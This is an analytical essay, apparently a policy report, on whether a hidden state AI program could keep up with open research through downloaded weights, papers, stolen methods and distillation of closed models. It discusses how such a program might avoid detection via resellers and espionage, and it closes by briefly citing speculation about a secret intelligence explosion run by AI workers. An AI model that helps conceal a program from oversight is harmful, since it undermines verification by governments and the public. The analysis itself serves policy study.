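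In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. In July the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider about as strong as Mythos Preview at building attacks, was released in August. The restriction therefore gave defenders about four months before a comparable model could be downloaded.

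The longer estimates are probably the better guide for a hidden program, because its engineers would need a model for long, unfamiliar tasks, not for questions that resemble public tests. Even a gap of six to eight months is short compared with the decades that someone with 16 chips would need to train such a model.

### What a program can't get from the weights

Weights don't improve after a program has downloaded them. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, 29 days more than at its release, because 29 days had passed. If developers kept publishing better models, the program could replace its copy every few months. If governments persuaded them to stop, the program would have to improve the last version itself. How quickly that version fell behind would depend on how fast the leading developers progressed.

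Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed models could also pull ahead of open ones by training directly on feedback from their users. Cursor already does something like this, and can release an improved model several times a day. A hidden program has no customers, so it could not do the same.

The weights also come without a recipe for the next model. Z.ai published neither the training data nor the methods specific to GLM-5.2. *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives slightly more detail about the earlier GLM-5, including that Z.ai pre-trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. Since GLM-5 uses 40 billion weights for each token, that run took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outsiders can estimate the size of the run, but they can't tell which text Z.ai chose or which attempts failed. The program's engineers could keep training GLM-5, but they would need their own recipe to build a larger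 base model.

Cursor has now reached that point. It is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which owns the Colossus 2 data center, and plans to use ten times as much compute in total. If that means ten times the estimate for Composer 2.5, the run would take about 11 days on Colossus 2's million H100-equivalents, at the efficiency assumed for the warehouse, and about three years in the warehouse.

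## Which advances can be learned from a paper

To train a base model larger than any it can download, a hidden program needs a training recipe, and published papers are the easiest place to find one. How much they help depends on the kind of advance. A page may be enough to describe a new network design or training procedure, but some designs improve results only in very large runs. Other advances consist mainly of data, or work only on particular chips. Training also requires know-how that people rarely write down, such as which settings keep a large run from failing.

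### Ideas that fit on a page

An optimizer is the procedure that turns a model's mistakes into adjustments to its weights. For years most developers used AdamW, and some have since switched to the newer Muon. Implementing Muon takes only a short piece of code, so a hidden program could try it on the day its staff read about it. Muon also seems to help small training runs about as much as large ones, according to studies cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

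For that paper, Hans Gundlach and his colleagues, most of them at MIT, trained a model of 3.6 million weights with and without each of several such ideas. A different formula inside the network, called SwiGLU, made training 17% more efficient, and a better way of marking word order made it 44% more efficient. If the gains from four such changes had multiplied, training would have been 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Testing one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributes. The earlier estimate, in which twelve gains of 10% made training three times as efficient, is probably too high for the same reason.

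Papers that introduced a method also tended to report larger gains from it than later papers comparing it with other methods, and larger gains than Gundlach and colleagues found. A program's staff could read all these papers right away, but they would have to run their own comparisons to learn which ideas were worth using.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He notes that he has never trained a language model, but the MIT group's total is lower, at about 2.6-fold for the improvements whose benefit they think doesn't depend on scale. That total combines the 1.33-fold gain they measured with a roughly twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, a figure they took from other studies and didn't test. A hidden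 program would get nearly all of these gains, but they are a small part of the progress that most estimates report.

### Advances that pay off only at scale

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it. The Transformer, which Google researchers published that year, compares the tokens in a passage with one another directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same web text, in models of up to 29 million weights. They recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and fitted a curve to the results:

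loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss, and it was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer's loss, an LSTM's compute has to grow in proportion to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

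The advantages quoted earlier, 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, come from the first version of the paper. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP and including some smaller improvements gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. That number has attracted much attention because it could almost by itself explain why measured software progress looks so fast.

The estimate is also fragile because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about six orders of magnitude. Anson Ho calls it heroic in his Epoch AI essay. A 2026 revision of the paper changed the fits and cut the estimated total for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. The revision also tests a gap between the two exponents that is 25% smaller or larger than measured. The total then ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the curves still have to match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and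 from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold if they don't.

The result may also depend on the settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The experiments ran for three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, so a better-funded group could check the result at a much larger scale. The direction of the finding looks more reliable than its size, because the move to the Transformer and one other scale-dependent change accounted for most of the measured progress in every variation the researchers tried.

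That other change is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Developers followed the Kaplan rule until 2022, when the Chinchilla paper showed that they should train smaller models on more text. The new rule takes one line to state. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two rules are about equally good at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the newer one gives a gain of roughly tenfold or more in the largest runs, so a developer with only a few chips would have gained little or nothing from reading the Chinchilla paper when it came out.

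If a future advance scales as the Transformer did, and a hidden program trains with a hundredth of the open developers' compute, the open developers' gain would be about six times the program's, based on the fitted curves. The program would still be better off than before, but the open developers' advantage in effective compute would grow from 100 times to about 600 times.

This matters more for smaller programs. In three months, the warehouse with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, large enough to benefit from every scale-dependent advance measured so far. Sixteen chips running for the same time would reach 5 × 10²² FLOP and get about a twelfth of the warehouse's gain from an advance like the Transformer. The argument that a reader gets the idea but little of the benefit therefore applies best to a program with only 16 chips.

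### What scale does to the measured rate

Scale-dependent advances also distort estimates of how fast software improves. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who settle on one modern Transformer design and afterwards only train bigger models. Although nobody has invented anything, the developers' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A hidden program with a fixed stock of chips would get none of this growth.

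Forethought works out the difference using the paper's first version. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers who increased their compute at the historical pace, doubling about every seven months. For someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer. MIRI's threefold yearly rate is therefore probably too high for a program that can't add chips. This problem affects Scher's catch-up figures less, since he counted only later models that reached the same score with less compute.

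The Forethought article concludes that a ceiling on training runs would hold up better than MIRI assumes, so governments would have less need to ban research. It also concludes that slowing algorithmic progress while compute grows, as the AI Futures Project recommends, would be harder than the group hopes. Training runs in the group's scenario grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035, and good ideas are hard to miss at that scale. If nobody had invented the Transformer, a badly built one would still beat an LSTM perhaps 100-fold today, and someone would notice. Open researchers would publish more ideas, but fewer of them would work in a hidden facility whose chips were bought years earlier, so the effects on a hidden program would partly cancel.

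It is unclear how many recent advances follow this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with a twofold gain at any size, but the Forethought article cites two later studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, with the gain rising with compute in both. The article's author also thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, because a model that almost never solves a problem leaves nothing to reinforce, though nobody has measured this cleanly.

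Some progress may favor small training runs instead. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, LSTMs still do better than Transformers on some tasks, and research may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than it creates new ones. That would suit a program that aims only to match what others have already achieved.

### The argument that most progress is data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that people credit clever methods with gains that came from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 Alibaba model, which he says has practically the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but is vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests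 used to judge models. He also cites AI companies' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell expert-written examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran much the same experiment. They took a public training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent. Adding separate effects for data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a program could adopt a new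 dataset without also copying the recipe its creators used.

Data may not matter this much at the leading edge. The models tested were tiny, and small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little room for low-quality text. Patel and Han think large models may do better with more text of lower quality. The Forethought article cites a paper that found filtering helps at small scale but eventually does harm. Much of the work on model design was also meant to stop large runs from breaking down, and that benefit doesn't appear as a saving in small runs. The experiments found a total improvement of 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate, so they missed some of the improvement.

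If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Ho doesn't think their designs differ enough to explain that. Synthetic data and distillation can save a great deal of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities using 3% of its training compute. But Ho also notes that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

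Byrnes checks his own view against nanochat, a public recipe for matching the 2019 model GPT-2 with $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. He guesses that this 600-fold drop in cost comes from sixfold cheaper hardware, eightfold better data, fivefold better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold better use of the chips. If he is right, better data contributed the most, and anyone can download all of that data.

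A hidden program could copy public training data on the day it is released, but not data that companies buy or build for themselves. Patel and Han used only public text, most of it from the same archive of web pages. The private material Millidge describes includes training environments that reproduce sites such as Airbnb and Amazon down to the pixel, along with recordings of people using them. A program that read about these environments in a paper would still have to build them, though it could recover part of their value by distilling a model that learned from them.

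### Methods for particular chips

FlashAttention rearranges the Transformer's main calculation to make better use of a graphics chip's memory. Its formulas and code are public, but the benefit depends on having chips with the right kind of memory. Byrnes reports that the original version tripled the speed of some training setups. He estimates that this sort of tuning can make a careless first version up to 20 times faster, and that a further threefold gain may still be possible many months later.

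These gains are limited because no chip can run faster than its maximum speed. Leading developers have to repeat much of the tuning whenever they buy new chips or connect more of them, and may end the year using the same share of their hardware's speed as they did at the start. Most of that work would not help a hidden program with old chips, but the program could reach the limit for its own chips and stay there with little further tuning.

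### What happened when others copied DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper describing the main method, but withheld the training data and settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many attempts to fill these gaps. Those attempts make R1 one of the best available tests of what can be learned from a paper and a set of weights.

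Most teams tried to match the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They collected public problems in mathematics and programming, had R1 write solutions, and used software or another AI model to discard the wrong ones. They then trained an existing open-weight model on the rest. The scores below are for models with 32 billion weights on the 2024 edition of the high school mathematics exam mentioned earlier.

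| Project | Training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 (private) | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

Within about four months, two outside groups had equaled DeepSeek's result without its data. Light-R1 did it with a tenth as many examples, by keeping the problems that weaker models usually got wrong. The copies may look slightly better than they are. Only the Light-R1 and LIMO teams reported checking that their training problems didn't overlap with well-known tests, and the Light-R1 team found questions from another mathematics test in several of the public datasets.

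All four relied at least partly on R1's answers, so this was mainly a success for open weights. Using the paper's reinforcement learning method without a teacher model was harder. In April 2025 the best open attempt with a model of 7 billion weights scored 43.3% on the same exam, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025). DeepSeek's distilled model of that size had scored 55.5%. The two models were trained in different ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the teacher helped.

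The teams also published details that DeepSeek had left out. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found that training on 94,000 of its problems worked better than training on all 220,000, probably because the rest were easier. Another group had been discarding three-quarters of R1's solutions because a rule-based checker rejected them. When it used an AI model as the checker instead, it kept 73%. A hidden program could have learned all this by reading the survey a few months later.

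Know-how about large training runs is harder to recover, because few outsiders can afford to rediscover it. Even small reproductions run into trouble. Patel and Han's version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on one of the text collections. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with an older optimizer unless they used small batches, a setting they took from another paper. By contrast, Ai2 had published the right settings for small versions of its OLMo 2 model, so Patel and Han could use those.

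### Why readers need a laboratory of their own

Research on companies suggests that these difficulties are normal. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. The paper argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. Earlier studies had found that firms with their own research programs made better use of other people's discoveries. The paper adds evidence from psychology, such as an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Brief exposure is not enough, and a firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to catch up later.

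Secrecy would make it harder to learn from outside research. Many firms rely on a gatekeeper, who follows outside work and explains it to colleagues, and a secret program would have security reasons to let only a few people handle outside material. Cohen and Levinthal think a single gatekeeper works badly when a field is changing quickly and nobody can predict which part of the organization will need a discovery. They also warn that a group with its own specialized language can become closed to outside ideas, and they cite a finding that project teams communicate less with outsiders the longer they stay together. Staff who had spent ten years together at a hidden site would be an extreme case. They also couldn't contact a paper's author to ask why their version of its method didn't work.

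Cohen and Levinthal studied ordinary firms, and they don't say how much research is enough. A state that recruited experienced people from open laboratories would start with a good deal of absorptive capacity, and capable open-weight models could probably help its staff interpret and test new papers. The computing time needed for tests varies enormously. Repeating the MIT experiments would take the warehouse minutes, but checking whether an advance helps at 10²⁵ FLOP would take about a month, and the program would have to do this for each promising idea.

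### What arrives at once, late or never

| Kind of advance | Example | When a hidden program benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Compact idea | Muon | At once, after small tests |
| Scale-dependent advance | Transformer, Chinchilla rule | Reads it at once, but benefits only as far as its chips allow |
| Public data | Filtered web text | At once |
| Private data and environments | Replicas of commercial websites | Never directly, partly through distillation |
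| Method for particular chips | FlashAttention | At once if it has those chips |
| Unwritten know-how | R1's training settings | Months later if others can afford to rediscover it, otherwise perhaps never |

Withholding papers would mainly keep a hidden program from learning compact ideas, scale-dependent ideas and the know-how that imitators publish. Most compact ideas add little on their own, so the program could miss many of them and lose only a few years of slow improvement. It already can't get private data and environments, which recent progress seems to depend on more and more.

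The exception is a rare, large change of design. Gundlach and colleagues found that the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72% of the measured gains up to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale), and they expect future progress to depend on similar leaps separated by long periods of small refinements. The Transformer paper was public from the start, and a program with 10,000 modern chips could have used it fully. If a comparably important design appeared in an open paper, a hidden program could start testing it within days and could gain more from that paper than from everything else published in the same decade.

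## How unpublished methods leak

Google published the Transformer, but a company that made a comparable discovery today would probably keep it secret for as long as it could. A hidden program would then have to learn the method from people or documents inside the company, or get part of the benefit by training on answers from the company's models. Unlike reading a paper, both routes bring the program into contact with someone who might notice it.

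### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

The weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, so a company can watch for large transfers. But secret methods can often be described in a few sentences, according to Toner (2026) in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner leads a Georgetown University center on technology and security and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. When researchers change jobs, they frequently carry such secrets in their heads, sometimes to another country.

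RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company could protect its methods. The difficulty depends on how complicated a method is, how many employees need it, where the company keeps it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. One training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in several engineers' memories, so securing the code protects only one copy.

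The researchers saw no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop said that the Transformer's central idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal. Rare design changes could help a hidden program more than any other advance, yet they are also among the easiest to explain in conversation.

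A thief can run stolen weights at once, but a stolen method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The method can then improve every model they train.

Toner lists three recent thefts, and others may have gone unnoticed. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. The Mercor breach may matter most here, because a hidden program can't get private training data from papers.

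### What RAND's experts feared

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten gave their input in writing. The experts judged which attackers could use each route and how well particular defenses would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find defenses that were too weak or needlessly strong. Most of the experts worked in security, and only one specialized in AI research. Their ratings are informed opinions about what could happen and don't measure how often leaks happen.

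The study lists 44 routes in nine groups. Four of the groups involve breaking into computer systems. The others cover weaknesses in AI tools, spying through people, surveillance and access to networks, physical entry, and suppliers. RAND had already identified 38 of the routes in a 2024 study of how to protect model weights. Most of the six new ones involve somebody talking, watching or listening.

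The participants worried most about the human routes. Some involve deliberate spying, but an employee can also give away a method by accident, in a conference talk or over dinner, and no software prevents that. The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the routes, because these depend more on the company's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. An internal AI assistant with access to most of a company's code could also reveal a project to colleagues who aren't supposed to know about it.

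The researchers then defined five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and insiders | Ten people for several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
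| 5 | The most capable states, in their top priorities | 1,000 people for years, $1 billion |

Many AI developers may already meet the first two levels, which are ordinary good practice. The third is roughly what defense contractors do. But a state that hides an AI program would presumably use its intelligence services, so only the fourth and fifth levels would be much of an obstacle. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each mount more than 100 operations of the fourth kind every year. A $10 million operation would cost about 3% as much as the warehouse's 10,000 chips, which is cheap if it yields a method that doubles their productivity.

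At the fourth level, researchers would do sensitive work on networks cut off from the internet, in rooms where they couldn't bring their own devices. They could work remotely only from fixed, approved places. The company would restrict their foreign travel, review their social media posts and require them to report relationships. It would also require them to take vacations, partly because irregularities tend to surface while they are away.

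At the fifth level nobody could work remotely on protected methods, and staff might have to live on site. No one could work on more than one of the most secret projects, which would be a problem because researchers in the field often combine ideas from several. The rules would apply even when systems failed. Building the facilities and vetting the staff could take years and would probably need government help. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The AI Futures Project guesses that 14% of progress would still leak under its strictest arrangement for continued research, which is similar.

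The experts mostly agreed on the costs and benefits of these measures, but not on whether they were worthwhile. Those with intelligence backgrounds generally considered heavy physical security essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it. Companies that attract researchers by letting them publish would presumably struggle to hire on these terms.

### Learning from a closed model's answers

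A program that can buy access to a closed model can also distill it. This gives the program some of the capabilities that the company's methods and private data produced, but doesn't reveal the methods themselves. Toner compares this to acquiring training data. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development, but it can't copy a whole model.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows that how much a model learns from a closed one depends on what the company reveals. The experiment used a small open-weight Meta model with 3 billion weights. On a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 3% after training on questions and bare answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on the written reasoning of closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On harder problems, the reasoning raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. The model learned less from summaries of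 the reasoning than from the full text. A company can therefore weaken distillation by showing customers less of the reasoning, though honest customers lose the explanations too. The small model started near zero, so these gains are a poor guide to what a strong model would learn.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It later told American lawmakers about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, which used more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The counts come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and, for Alibaba, from Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*:

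| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |

Others made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online journal. In April the White House accused China-based groups of distillation on an "industrial scale", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

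The strongest accusations came in a joint advisory of September 2026 from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. Some of the details look wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but those came out in August and September of that year. They also list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are public, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

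### How much distillation narrows the gap

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Reuters report draws on more than 300 Chinese documents. Distillation is not illegal, though American companies' terms restrict it, and Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique.

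Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that Chinese companies stay close to American ones through distillation and through chips they obtain despite export controls. Anthropic thinks that stopping both could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with at least several months now. The estimate doesn't separate the two causes, and Anthropic would gain commercially from stopping either.

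Several outsiders think distillation has a smaller effect. Toner doubts that it is the main factor. Kyle Chan told a House committee that it can improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to Chinese companies' own published innovations. Beren Millidge, who credits better data with most algorithmic progress, thinks distillation is oversold. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he calls it a helpful way to start teaching a model to reason, but doubts that Chinese companies would slow down much without it.

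The exchange counts are inconclusive. If each of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 58 billion, a five-hundredth of the text that Z.ai used to pre-train GLM-5. But post-training needs far less data than pre-training. The Light-R1 team matched DeepSeek's distilled model with about 79,000 examples, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have been valuable. The outsiders' view seems more likely to be right, because distillation can't supply the chips or the base model, and Chinese companies have clearly developed good methods of their own.

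A program also gains less from distilling closed models if it can download strong open-weight ones. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now good enough teachers that closed ones aren't needed. A hidden program would distill a closed model mainly for its lead of a few months over open ones.

### The risk of contact

A hidden program that distills a closed model in breach of its terms risks revealing that it exists, as well as losing its accounts. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore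 follow a leading developer closely, but such a sudden change is easy to notice.

A hidden program would be harder to identify than these companies because it would have no product plans or staff profiles to compare with its requests. Much of the other evidence about Chinese distillation comes from what the people involved published, and a program that published nothing would not leave this evidence. Reuters relied on papers, patents and job advertisements, and Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* drew on dozens of academic and industry papers.

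Resellers could also help hide a secret program. Uren describes a gray market that sells access to American models to Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, so the program would be one customer among many. Some resellers also sell records of other people's conversations to AI developers. But some pass off cheaper models as the best ones, and any of them could tell an investigator about an unusual buyer. Uren doubts that the US government can close this market. He thinks the government's short-lived export controls on two Anthropic models probably would have stopped distillation, but only because they stopped almost everyone from using the models.

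A program that gets its material secretly also has trouble checking it. The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. RAND's fourth level includes planting false information to trace leaks. If someone publishes a method that doesn't work, other researchers will probably find out and say so, but nobody will correct a stolen one. The warehouse's staff might spend a month of computing on a large test before realizing that the method was useless.

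Approaching an employee is riskier still, because the employee may report it. But even a caught spy might not expose the program. Governments already suspect China of taking AI secrets for its ordinary companies, so one more theft would not point to a hidden site. A state with a large open AI industry could also let its companies do the distilling and quietly pass on the results, though more people would then know that the program exists. The same theft would reveal much more if the state had no such industry, because it would have no innocent explanation for wanting the secrets.

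## Whether a hidden program can pass the open frontier

A hidden program could pass the open frontier without original ideas by stealing a training method that only one company uses and combining it with published research. Discoveries that its staff made and kept secret would also put it ahead. If the program had as many chips as the best-equipped open developers, it would lead them by the combined gains from these secret methods, because it could also use everything they publish.

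Equal chips is a large assumption, though. A program with a tenth of the open developers' chips would need private methods that made training more than ten times as efficient to pass them, and the gain would have to be larger still if some published methods work better at scale. The warehouse could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days, so it could beat some downloadable models long before it could beat everything a developer with more chips might build from the same papers.

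Private gains also expire, because other researchers eventually have the same ideas. A rough formula for the lead that remains is:

lead = (program's rate of discovery ÷ open researchers' rate) × time until others make the same discovery

Suppose a hidden program improves its software a tenth as fast as all open researchers together, and they find each of its improvements two years after it does. The program then always has two years of its own discoveries that open researchers lack, equal to about ten weeks of open progress. If they need only six months to find each improvement, its lead is under three weeks.

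If public research halted, nobody else would rediscover what a hidden program had found, and the program's lead would keep growing. After ten years at a tenth of today's pace, it would be a year's progress, at today's pace, past the point where public research stopped. A ban on publishing would therefore deprive the program of new papers but let its own discoveries keep it ahead for much longer.

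### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

People who wanted to exchange secret messages used to need a shared key, which a courier might carry between them. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in an internal paper that they could in principle do without one. He took the idea from a wartime Bell Telephone report, which described protecting phone calls by having the listener add noise to the line and later subtract it. Ellis couldn't find a mathematical function that would do the same for written messages. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in November 1973, using facts about prime numbers that were in any university library. Two months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson described a different method.

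In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea, now known as public-key cryptography, and a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ acknowledged its earlier work only in December 1997. It had been nearly seven years ahead on the idea and three years ahead on a workable method.

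GCHQ got little out of its secret discovery of public-key cryptography. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and nobody outside the agency could suggest other uses for them. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which let a reader check who sent a message, and GCHQ's mathematicians seem to have missed that idea.

A small secret group can evidently get ahead of open research while starting from the same published work, but the GCHQ case applies only partly to AI. Cocks reportedly worked out his encryption method in his head in about half an hour. A mathematician can check such a method on paper, but researchers have to test a new way of training AI by training models with it. Hardly anyone outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, so GCHQ had few rivals. A hidden AI program would have many, most of them looking for the same improvements,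 and would probably lose its leads sooner.

### How much computing past advances took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training advances that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation used for the experiments in each original paper. It found that about half of the advances were possible with eight H100s. The table lists five of the advances and how long their experiments would take on the hidden warehouse's chips and on the 16 chips that MIRI's draft would allow.

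| Advance | Year | FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 seconds | 2 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 3 minutes | 27 hours |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ | 7 hours | 6 months |
| Multi-head latent attention (saves memory when a model runs) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 11 hours | 9 months |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to guess several tokens ahead) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 27 hours | 2 years |

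The experiments behind all 36 advances took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The warehouse could repeat them in less than five days, while 16 chips would need more than seven years. Nine of the advances took almost no computation, mostly because they are more efficient ways of doing identical calculations. But some of these nine needed many chips at once. Developing one scheme for dividing a model among chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s, so a program with 16 chips couldn't repeat that work however long it ran them.

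Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That conclusion suits his employer, MIRI, which wants limits on research as well as on computing power. But he acknowledges that his figures omit failed experiments, later checks at larger scale, post-training, and everything that closed companies don't publish. If a hundred failures lay behind every published success, the warehouse would need about 14 months to repeat all the experiments, which is still manageable for a program that expects to run for a decade. He also thinks that researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments and look for ideas that suit small systems.

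However, among advances that took any real computation, the computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett extrapolates a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. The warehouse would need three days to perform that much computation, and if the trend continued to 2033, it would need about ten months for the median advance. A program with a fixed stock of chips could therefore test ideas easily at first but hardly at all later. MIRI's worry about small sites thus seems better founded for the early years of an agreement, and the AI Futures Project's confidence seems better founded for the later ones.

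Post-training may be getting expensive faster. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares it to pre-training at the beginning of 2023, when few groups outside the big companies could still afford the full process. He also sees large gaps in the open literature on ideas that will matter in five or more years. A hidden program that worked on those ideas could expect to keep its discoveries to itself for longer.

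OpenRSI, which turns real open projects into tests for AI research agents, gives an idea of how much compute such research now takes. One run of its sample post-training task takes 20,864 H100-hours, and one run of its pre-training task takes 18,432. The warehouse could finish either run in about two hours, while 16 chips would need seven or eight weeks. A researcher would need many such runs to improve on the starting recipe.

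### Whether AI can replace the missing researchers

A hidden program is short of people because it can't advertise for staff. According to *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about AI companies, a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which would make a large project much easier to keep secret. AI workers can't leave the building, and their owners can record everything they do and erase their memories. The essay concludes that a secret runaway improvement in AI is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

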